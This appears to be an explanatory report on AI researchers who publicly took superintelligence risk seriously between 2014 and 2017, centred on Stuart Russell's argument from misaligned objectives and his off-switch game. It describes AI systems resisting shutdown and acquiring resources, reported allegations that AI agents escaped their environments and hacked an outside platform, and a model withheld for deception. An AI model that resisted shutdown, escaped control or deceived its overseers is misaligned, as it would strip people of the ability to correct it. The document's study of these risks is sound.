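# Prominent AI researchers who publicly took superintelligence risk seriously, 2014 to 2017

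## The dispute over what AI researchers thought, and four claims to keep apart

Between 2014 and 2017, several prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers said publicly that machines might one day become far more intelligent than people, and that this could go very badly. Others expected such machines and welcomed them, and some doubted the danger but still thought somebody should study it. Much of the press gave a simpler account, in which outsiders (a famous physicist, two billionaires and an Oxford philosopher) were worried and the people who built AI were not.

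The philosopher was Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. He used "superintelligence" to mean a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because the machine would also have to outdo people at things like science, persuasion, strategy and designing AI.

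### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence, including sped-up emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces. He thought AI was the most plausible, as Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a journal review of Bostrom's book. Engineers can copy and edit software and give it more memory and processing power, which nobody can do with a brain.

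How fast might a system go from roughly human ability to far beyond it? Here Bostrom took up an old idea, the intelligence explosion: rapid growth in machine intelligence when AI systems improve AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, Good reasoned, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can. Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a ratio:

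rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make it smarter. At first, human developers supply the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as optimization power. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave another reason to expect rapid growth. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the right algorithms prove very hard to find, whoever finds them will be able to run huge numbers of copies at once.

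The argument that superintelligence is dangerous depends on two further theses about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have a goal that people would consider sensible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. Bostrom's stock example, which he repeated in a 2014 interview (*Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*), is a superintelligent agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it might eliminate people because they could switch it off, and it might use the atoms in their bodies for paperclips. He thought most possible final goals had similar implications,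 and that no one yet knew how to give a machine one that did not. He therefore called superintelligence an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Brundage was persuaded that the subject deserved serious research, but he did not think Bostrom had settled how fast AI would improve. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who saw no plausible way one project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world, since innovation happens in many places at once. He also cited Katja Grace, a researcher who had found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably makes it progress faster, which weakens the link between effort and growth in Bostrom's ratio. Finally, he quoted Yoshua Bengio, head of the machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, the neural-network method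 behind much of the decade's progress. Bengio suspected that AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, one that human intelligence may face too. Bengio added that people could offer only "informed guesses" on this point.

Bostrom made no claim that any of this was close. Asked how long we had before a machine became superintelligent, he answered, "Nobody knows."

### The warnings, and the reply

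The warnings that made headlines came from people better known than Bostrom. Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, signed one in May 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared. He and three co-authors wrote in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That December he went further in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

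Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on August 3, 2014, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014) reproduced the tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In October Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", a line Kedmey (2014) used in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He also called AI the biggest existential threat, but more tentatively than most of the coverage suggested. The fuller wording in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) begins "If I were to guess" and includes "probably".

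Bill Gates joined them in late January 2015, when he wrote in answer to a question on Reddit, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Quartz reported the comment in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. Gates had been more careful about a week earlier, in an interview preserved in a forum post titled *Bill Gates*. He said then that the problem of a powerful AI with conflicting goals was well worth studying, but that he was not among those who wanted to stop or slow the work because of it.

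Within days, on January 30, the magazine Popular Science replied with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). "Genuine A.I. researchers", the magazine wrote, "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future." Within a month or so, the website Fusion ran an interview with Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In the interview, now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted both pieces, and a similar one by the writer Ramez Naam, at the start of *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), his list of researchers who disagreed.

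### No expert, or few experts

"AI researchers are not worried" can mean that none of them are, or that hardly any are, and press reports used both meanings. Popular Science's January sentence reads most naturally as "none". The magazine's March print edition carried a shorter piece, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, which said only that "few are particularly worried about runaway superintelligence". Fusion's reporter never claimed unanimity, noting that "not all AI practitioners are as sanguine" and naming Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) makes a still weaker claim in its headline, since many scientists can dismiss a fear that many others share.

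A single AI expert who expressed worry is enough to refute "no AI expert is worried". A list of names is therefore the right kind of evidence, but each entry must be checked to confirm that the person is an AI expert and did express worry. Alexander was answering this version of the claim. He described the attitude he was arguing against as the belief that some academics and businesspeople might be concerned "but never real experts in the field".

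A list of worried researchers does very little to refute the claim that "few AI experts are worried", because it doesn't show what share of the field they represent. Ten credible names would be half of a field with twenty leading researchers, but only one in two hundred if there were two thousand. Finding the share requires defining who belongs to the field, choosing a sample without regard to opinion, and getting enough responses that the missing answers could not change the result. Several groups tried this between 2012 and 2016, with mixed success.

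The articles did not have that evidence either. Popular Science's January piece drew on four people, two of them founders of the same startup, Vicarious, and Fusion interviewed one person. Popular Science said it had picked its experts for their research in machine learning and not for anything they had said before. That is a fair precaution against cherry-picking, but it doesn't make up for the small sample.

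The ambiguity continued after the first round of coverage. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". The two headlines are compatible, because most experts could be unconcerned even though Russell, also an expert, was worried.

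### Four claims

"Worried" is a vague word as well. A researcher who appears in the press as worried, or as not worried, may be taking a position on any of four claims:

- Possibility: people can build a superintelligence.
- Danger: a superintelligence could be catastrophic for humanity.
- Research: some work on that danger is worthwhile now.
- Priority: that work deserves far more effort than it gets, or should change what the field is trying to achieve.

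A researcher can accept some of these four claims and reject others. A roboticist might expect machines to outthink us before the century is over and to be better company than we are. This person accepts possibility but sees no danger. A professor might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and still want a few good people to look into it. This is coherent because, with about seven billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all of them averages out at seven million deaths, which easily justifies a few salaries. A third researcher might think such a machine could kill us all, but that there is nothing useful to do until we know how it would work. This person accepts danger but rejects research.

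Real people took positions much like these. Ng is close to the third speaker. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but objected that he did not know how to "productively work on that" now. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, disputed the danger itself. He called the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" in an article that Polhemus (2015) summarized in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*. Gates accepted research but rejected any halt.

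The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, made a strong form of the priority claim. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (November 2014), it argued that, at the margin, much less top talent should go into climate change and much more into AI safety.

The word "could" in the danger claim can mean anything from a one-in-a-thousand chance to a better-than-even one. Two researchers may both say that superintelligence could be catastrophic but disagree widely about how likely that is, so a probability, where someone gave one, is more informative than the bare statement.

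Much of the press argument was about when advanced AI would arrive, which is not one of the four claims. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, accepted all four, and he wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. He argued for starting early because the safety problem would probably take several decades to solve. Many of the skeptical articles pointed out how limited AI was in 2015, but that does not rebut his argument.

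Popular Science's January article made two different claims in one paragraph. It said that genuine researchers were "not worried", and that they see superintelligence as "a low-priority research topic". The first claim means that there is no danger, or at least no sudden one, while the second means only that the topic is not a research priority. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, kept these claims apart more carefully than most in its 2015 overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. Its staff looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, which they noted "is distinct from saying that they won't necessarily materialize", and found the arguments they turned up largely unconvincing.

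### Who counts, and what counts as saying so

To test the press's claim, this report defines an AI researcher as someone who has done original technical work on AI, either in published research or by directing the technical side of building AI systems. Physicists do not qualify just by signing letters about AI. The Independent's article is harder to classify. Readers saw it as a physicist's warning because the headline attributed it to Hawking, and two of his three co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were also physicists. But the third was Russell, a leading AI researcher who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The article appeared two months before Bostrom's book.

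Prominence is a matter of degree, but a senior post at a strong university, widely cited work or the technical leadership of a major laboratory is enough. Founders who have stopped publishing are harder to classify. By 2015, Hans Moravec was a former professor of robotics at Carnegie Mellon University and the founder of a company that makes vision systems for industrial robots. It seems wrong to exclude him, since researchers don't lose their reputation when they stop publishing. But he was no longer a working academic, and anyone citing him as evidence of what the field thought in 2015 should mention that.

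A public statement is something the person wrote, said on the record or signed. A signature commits the signer only to the text of the letter. GiveWell's staff could not tell how far the signers of a January 2015 open letter on AI research meant to endorse work on loss of control in particular. Bengio told Popular Science in 2015 that the fear-mongering was what worried people in his field. Years later he publicly stated his own concern about AI, as Asterisk's *Why Worry?* records, but that later statement is not evidence of what he thought in 2015.

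Second-hand remarks are harder to assess. Alexander's entry for David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago, includes someone else's account of a conversation in which McAllester supposedly said that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. McAllester wrote on his own blog that "no one can really predict" when human-level AI will arrive, and that it seemed prudent to consider how to make it friendly. The two are compatible, but the blog is much more cautious, and a person's own words should settle the matter where they exist. Russell reported, more vaguely, that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. He may well have been right, but the private views of unnamed colleagues are not public statements, and nobody else can check them.

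## Stuart Russell's argument from misaligned objectives

Russell's views are much easier to check than those of his unnamed colleagues, because he has published them since the 1990s. He was an established AI researcher who had co-written the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Unlike Musk and Gates, he also supported his worry with an argument that other researchers could examine step by step.

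### From a textbook question to a public argument

The first edition of Russell's textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In an April 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell said that people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much", probably because success seemed too far away. In his lecture slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he compares the question to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*. A character asks a panel of feuding literary theorists, "What if you were right?", and none of them seems to have considered it. Asking AI researchers "What if you succeed?" can cause similar confusion.

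In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of the field had no interest in the long-run effects of major advances. The third edition of the textbook, in 2009, explained the intelligence explosion and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on its dangers. So Russell took the risk seriously before Bostrom's book came out, though he did not form his view in isolation from the small group who already held it.

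The workshop story comes from GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes that the charity evaluator's staff compiled some months before the book came out. Russell expected powerful AI to be good on balance, but he saw a very wide range of possible outcomes. He gave several reasons for his colleagues' silence. The subject seemed like science fiction, and the people who raised it usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers invested in the benefits of AI sometimes took talk of risk as technophobia. Thinking about remote dangers also took time away from current projects.

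He saw the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem as the main obstacle. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to build one. He thought that publishing it and getting some useful results would take a few years, and that government science funders were unlikely to pay before then.

His article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek followed in May. Russell also used its line about the biggest event in human history in his slides. They included an imaginary email exchange in which a superior alien civilization warns that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and humanity replies with an out-of-office message.

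Russell's fullest short statement of his argument came that November, in a comment on the website Edge. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier had called the fear of AI a distraction with a religious flavor (Lanier, 2014). He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people, and argued that society should worry about the drones because it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm send them out. Edge invited comments on the essay and on the wider subject, including Bostrom's book. Russell complained that many of the other contributors were answering bad arguments, such as crude extrapolations of Moore's law or stories in which a machine spontaneously becomes conscious and evil, and then gave what he considered the good argument.

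### The argument, step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI research makes machines better at choosing actions that score well on an objective. The objective takes the form of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which the system acts to make as high as possible. Presumably a human designer writes it.
2. That utility function may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down.
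3. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task.
4. Therefore a highly capable system with the wrong objective could do irreversible harm to humanity, especially if the internet connects it to most of the world's information and infrastructure.

The opening premise describes ordinary AI research. Russell stressed that the field's mainstream goal was to improve decisions for any objective whatever, and that companies and governments were spending billions a year on it. In another essay for Edge, he noted that AI had followed economics, statistics and operations research in treating the objective as supplied from outside. If the results are bad, researchers blame the utility function and not the AI system. Russell thought this let them overlook that "being better at making decisions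 is not the same as making better decisions."

Russell told GiveWell that nobody knows how to encode an objective that carries no risk of unacceptable decisions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a machine with rewards, does not avoid this problem, because somebody still has to define what triggers the reward. Russell liked to quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot easily interfere with a machine must first make certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". He also liked the story of King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally.

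The premise about survival and resources is the instrumental convergence thesis from Bostrom's book, and Russell also credited Omohundro. In his lecture slides *AI*, Russell explained that death isn't bad in itself for a machine, but "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". The premise does not apply to every program. Russell discussed DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, with Quanta Magazine. All of DQN's actions are moves inside the game, so it cannot protect its power supply or tamper with the console to raise its score. A system that acts in the physical world might be able to do both. The premise therefore applies only to a machine that has a wide range of actions and understands enough to predict their consequences.

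Russell's conclusion is weaker than a prediction, since he wrote that he needed no proof that AI would end the world, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He did not say how large that possibility was. His premises also leave open whether anyone will build such a machine before learning how to give it a good objective. Russell's slides give a reason to fear that someone will, which is that small improvements are worth billions once a product works well enough to use. He called the result an industry arms race.

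### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Russell argued that a machine will often change things its objective does not mention. If a system optimizes an objective that depends on only k of the world's n variables, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

This happens because the variables compete for the same resources. Suppose a machine controls ten units of land, each of which can hold either a factory or forest, and its objective counts only factories. Here n is two and k is one. Forest takes up land that could hold factories, so the machine's best plan is ten factories and no forest, even though its objective doesn't penalize forest. Now suppose that people want both, and that the number of factories multiplied by the units of forest is a fair measure of their welfare.

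| Factories built | Forest left | Machine's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A weak machine that can convert three units of land looks helpful, and one that can convert five looks better. Beyond five units, each improvement in the machine's abilities makes people worse off, even though its score keeps rising. The objective was wrong from the start, but testing a weak system might not reveal the mistake.

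Mentioning forest in the objective is not enough either. If the designer awards one point for a factory and 0.9 for a unit of forest, the machine gains 0.1 points each time it replaces a unit of forest with a factory, so it clears all ten units. Russell admitted in his second Edge essay that nobody yet understood how much the damage from small errors like this grows as decision-making improves.

Russell qualified his claim with "often", and it does have exceptions. If factories could stand on only six of the ten units, the other four would stay forest. An objective with a ceiling, such as "build three factories", gives the machine no reason to build a fourth, though it might still take extra land to make sure the three get built. Russell's claim is strongest for objectives that have no upper limit and draw on resources that people also need.

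### Etzioni's objection: intelligence is not autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought the fear of AI rested on a confusion. The dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", he wrote in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), extracts published by the University of Washington's computer science department. He said that expecting AI to start acting for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He was still making the point in October 2017, when he used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go, as an example in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology. He said AlphaGo did not even know it had won, and called it a savant, intelligent in a narrow sense but not autonomous.

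"Autonomy" can mean choosing one's own ultimate goals or acting without a person approving each step. Russell's argument requires only the second, because the designer supplies the purpose and the machine needs only the freedom to choose the means. He wrote in his slides, "One need assume only competent decision making." Etzioni's calculator is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to develop purposes of their own, but it doesn't answer Russell, who never assumed that they would.

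Etzioni could still reply that people need not grant machines that freedom, a possibility Russell took seriously. He described to GiveWell the difference between agents, which make decisions, and theorem-provers, which only judge whether a proposition is valid. A superintelligent theorem-prover would still be somewhat dangerous, but mostly only to the extent that people chose to act on its output. But agents also have greater potential benefits, so people have a strong incentive to build them.

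Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit that four groups brought against five AI companies, alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. It also describes other cyberattacks in which models acted without human intervention, including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. These are allegations, not court findings. If they are true, AI systems had combined intelligence and autonomy in the sense Russell's argument requires by 2026, even if no machine had invented a purpose of its own.

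Other critics argued that AI need not have dangerous drives. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that fears of AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that leaving these drives out makes no difference, because a machine would pursue survival and resources as subgoals of whatever objective people gave it. This is a fair reply for systems that plan widely in the world, and it shows how much his argument depends on the premise that they would pursue these subgoals.

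### Brooks's objection: centuries away

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then founded Rethink Robotics. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), published three days before Lanier's essay, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

Brooks argued that deep learning could identify a picture of a cat but had no concept of what a cat was, and that a Roomba had no concept of people. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades writing down common sense in millions of logical sentences without achieving even a simple understanding of the world. People had been flying for over a century before anyone got a winged machine to land on a branch, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. Brooks thought that, with spectacular luck, we might have AI with the intentions of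 a lizard within 30 years.

This objection is mostly about timing. One of Russell's answers was that a distant danger can still require early work. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting forty-nine years to act. He replied similarly to Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, saying that AI research was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

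His other answer was a story from physics that he often repeated in these years. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, while crossing a road near Russell Square in London, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one atom trigger reactions in others. Russell wrote in his November reply that the gap between an expert calling something impossible and the breakthrough may be hours, rather than the centuries that "Rod Brooks suggests".

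The story is true, but Russell drew slightly too much from it. The idea took Szilard less than a day, but his demonstration with uranium came five and a half years later, on March 3, 1939. That evening left him with "very little doubt" that the world was headed for grief. In both sets of slides, Russell placed those words directly under the 1933 date, which makes the danger seem to have arisen overnight.

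It is also a single case, chosen because the expert turned out to be wrong. Brooks gave an example of how a field can also spend decades expecting a breakthrough that does not come. He cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found a strong tendency to expect it in 15 to 25 years, no matter when the prediction was made. Experts did no better than anyone else.

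The analogy does show that an eminent scientist can be confident something won't happen and be wrong. This weakens Brooks's figure of a "few hundred years", which was also hard to reconcile with his own view that the time scale was "a completely open question". The analogy gives no reason to expect superintelligence soon, and Russell did not claim to have one. He told Quanta that two or three problems stood out, such as getting a machine to form abstract actions like "unlock the door", and that if those were solved, he saw no clear major obstacle to human-level AI. Russell later disclosed in MIT Technology Review that he had answered "more than 25 years" when Etzioni polled researchers about superintelligence in 2016.

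Twelve years on, Brooks's timetable looks much too slow for language and reasoning. AI systems can now explain how a cat differs from a dog or a salamander, one of his examples of what deep learning would not provide. His argument about bodies holds up better. He thought a dangerous AI would need hands, or other tools, that could outdo ours, and in November 2026 Robohub reported that a new study from the AI100 project listed embodied AI among the field's open grand challenges. Russell did not accept that a machine needed hands. He argued that an internet connection would be enough to affect humanity, since people do so with words.

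Brooks later made a different objection that did not depend on dates. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal could not fail to understand that it was causing problems for the people who set the goal. Russell agreed that it might well understand this. But if the machine's objective never included what people are losing, knowing about the loss gives it no reason to stop. In the land example, the machine can know that people love forests and still build the tenth factory. Brooks's objection works only if understanding what people want brings some motivation to provide it, which the orthogonality thesis denies.

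### Whose values?

A harder problem for Russell is that human values may not fit any utility function. A smoker may want a cigarette, want to quit, and regret either choice, and no single consistent scoring of outcomes describes that person well.

Preferences are even harder to define for a group than for one person. Suppose three people are deciding how to use a field. The first ranks forest above housing above factories, the second housing above factories above forest, and the third factories above forest above housing. Two of the three prefer forest to housing, two prefer housing to factories, and two prefer factories to forest. These majority preferences form a cycle, so a machine that tried to follow them would have no best option.

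Writing for Edge, Russell conceded that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and that values differ from place to place. He suggested to Quanta Magazine that machines could err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but added that this might be difficult. He hoped a machine could get most human values right, with "some bits and pieces left in the corners", and that this would be enough to show it could not be very harmful.

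Russell had reasons for hope. Machines could learn from the vast record of what people do and what they think of one another's actions, including, as he put it, who wins medals and who goes to jail, and could share what they learned. Companies would also have to solve part of the problem to sell their products, because a household robot that found the fridge empty and cooked the cat for the hungry children would destroy the market for household robots.

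The objection that humanity has no single utility function supports Russell's premise about values, because any utility function a designer installs would then be wrong for somebody. But it weakens his remedy. In November 2014 he called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and it is hard to prove that a machine matches values that may not exist in a definite form.

Proving that an AI system is beneficial poses a separate difficulty. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If an AI system could rewrite itself into any program, no general method could check that all its possible successors were safe. Russell hoped that real systems would have a narrower range of successors. Engineers can already prove that air traffic control software keeps planes apart, as long as the planes accelerate only within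 assumed limits. Russell did not know what the equivalent limits would be for a machine that learns from the world and redesigns itself.

### Learning what people want

Russell proposed that the machine learn what people value instead of being given an objective. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes behavior and infers what score the behavior seems intended to raise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine is given the score and learns what behavior will raise it.

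His usual example is a household robot watching its owner in the morning. The owner crawls out of bed, grinds some round brown things in a very noisy machine, does something complicated with steam and milk, and then seems happy. The robot should conclude that this person values coffee highly at this hour, without starting to want coffee itself. It learns the owner's preferences so that it can help satisfy them.

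But the same behavior can fit many scores. The owner may just enjoy the noise of the grinder, for example. Seeing the owner drink instant coffee in a hotel would count against that explanation but not rule out others. A score that rates every outcome equally fits any behavior, because nothing the owner does could then be a mistake. The machine therefore needs assumptions about which scores are plausible and how reliably people act on their own values. If it treats a smoker's every cigarette as a considered choice, it will misjudge what the smoker values.

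Just watching is also limited because a person who is good at a task shows the best way to do it, which may teach an observer little about what else they care about. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell presented as a two-player game, the human knows the value function and the robot does not, but both try to maximize it. The robot then has a reason to ask questions and explore cautiously, and the human has a reason to teach, even when teaching is not the most efficient way to get the job done.

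### The off-switch game

Russell thought it hopeless to rely on switching off a superintelligence with a fixed objective. The machine would fail at its task if it were switched off, so it would anticipate this and take steps to prevent it. By his account, "We can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common reply he got from AI researchers. He wrote that one might as well hope to beat AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares".

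Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about its objective. It should aim only to realize human values, start without knowing what they are, and treat human behavior as its best evidence about them. A small calculation shows why such a machine may prefer to have an off switch.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that it believes has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to people and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. It has three options:

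- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Propose the action and let an informed human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the human knows whether the action is worth +10 or −20. The human allows it in the first case and presses the off switch in the second, so the loss becomes zero. The human's choice gives the machine information it lacks. More generally, if the human is perfectly informed and shares the objective, deferring is never worse on average than acting or shutting down, because it replaces every bad outcome with zero and keeps every good one.

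This holds, however, only if the machine is uncertain and the human is reasonably reliable. A machine that is sure the action is worth +10 scores 10 whether it acts or defers, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 14e. This is better than shutting down as long as e is below about 0.43, so deferring is worthwhile even with a mediocre supervisor.

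If the machine is more confident, with a 0.9 probability of +10 and a 0.1 probability of −20, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so it defers only if the human errs less than about 18% of the time. A machine that learns more about human values will usually become more confident, and it then has less reason to submit to a fallible person. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but if it has confidently learned the wrong values, the off switch fails when people need it. Russell suggested starting with very broad assumptions about what people might want, so that the machine would not rule out the truth too early. He also suggested making it averse to risk.

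The game does not solve the problem of control, but it turned a worry that had seemed purely philosophical into a problem researchers could analyze mathematically. This is close to the framework Russell had told GiveWell was missing.

### Where Russell stood on the four claims

Russell accepted that superintelligence was possible and dangerous, and that research on the risk was needed and should be a priority. This makes him one of the clearest counterexamples to the press's account. He expected superintelligence to take a long time and did not estimate the probability of catastrophe. He warned of "species-ending problems" if machines with misaligned values became more capable than people, but the "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" he described could be very small. His writing from these years does not support citing him as predicting catastrophe.

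Russell wanted "to change the goals of the field itself", not just to secure more money or staff. Making AI beneficial would become part of what AI research means, just as containing the reaction is part of fusion research. To that end, he drafted the 2015 open letter, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley to work on provably beneficial systems.

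Russell did not call for a halt to AI research. He saw no conflict between AI's benefits and its safety, because people will only tolerate a powerful technology if they believe it is safe. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, for example, greatly reduced the growth of nuclear power. In November 2014 he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed both infeasible and misdirected.

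### Russell in 2026

By 2026 Russell was much more alarmed about AI companies and was calling for legislation. In January he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026, "It's time to get rid of the CEO") that companies working toward superintelligence should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

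In February, at a summit in New Delhi, Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, also reported that Russell believed each of the leading chief executives wanted to disarm but could not do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would throw its leader out. That spring he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. ABC News reported that he was paid $5,000 an hour to appear for Musk's side. That is a reason to rely more on his unpaid statements, though he had already said much the same in them.

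In the fall, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regretted using the term "alignment" in 2014 because people had taken it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considered unattainable.

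Russell's position has changed less than the headlines suggest. He had told Quanta in 2015 that some human values might always remain mysterious. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing from having an off switch. His view of regulation has changed more. He now wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, and according to InternetUA he preferred this to a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow development.

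## Warning of the danger while building the technology: Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's founders

While Russell studied the danger from a university, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis were running a company that aimed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. They had founded the company, DeepMind, in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg, a New Zealander, had written his doctoral thesis on "Machine Super Intelligence". Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took a PhD in neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

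Both men easily qualify as AI researchers. Unlike Russell, neither set out his case at length in these years. Their views have to be pieced together from interviews, conference panels and jointly signed texts, and journalists often filled in what these sources left out.

### Legg's 2011 interview

Legg gave his most detailed answers about AI risk three years before Bostrom's book appeared. He was replying to the blogger Alexander Kruel, who was emailing researchers questions and posting their answers on LessWrong, a community blog. Kruel told them he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate how academics saw the subject. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email.

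Kruel asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive if no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg gave it a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050.

Kruel also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg said this depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

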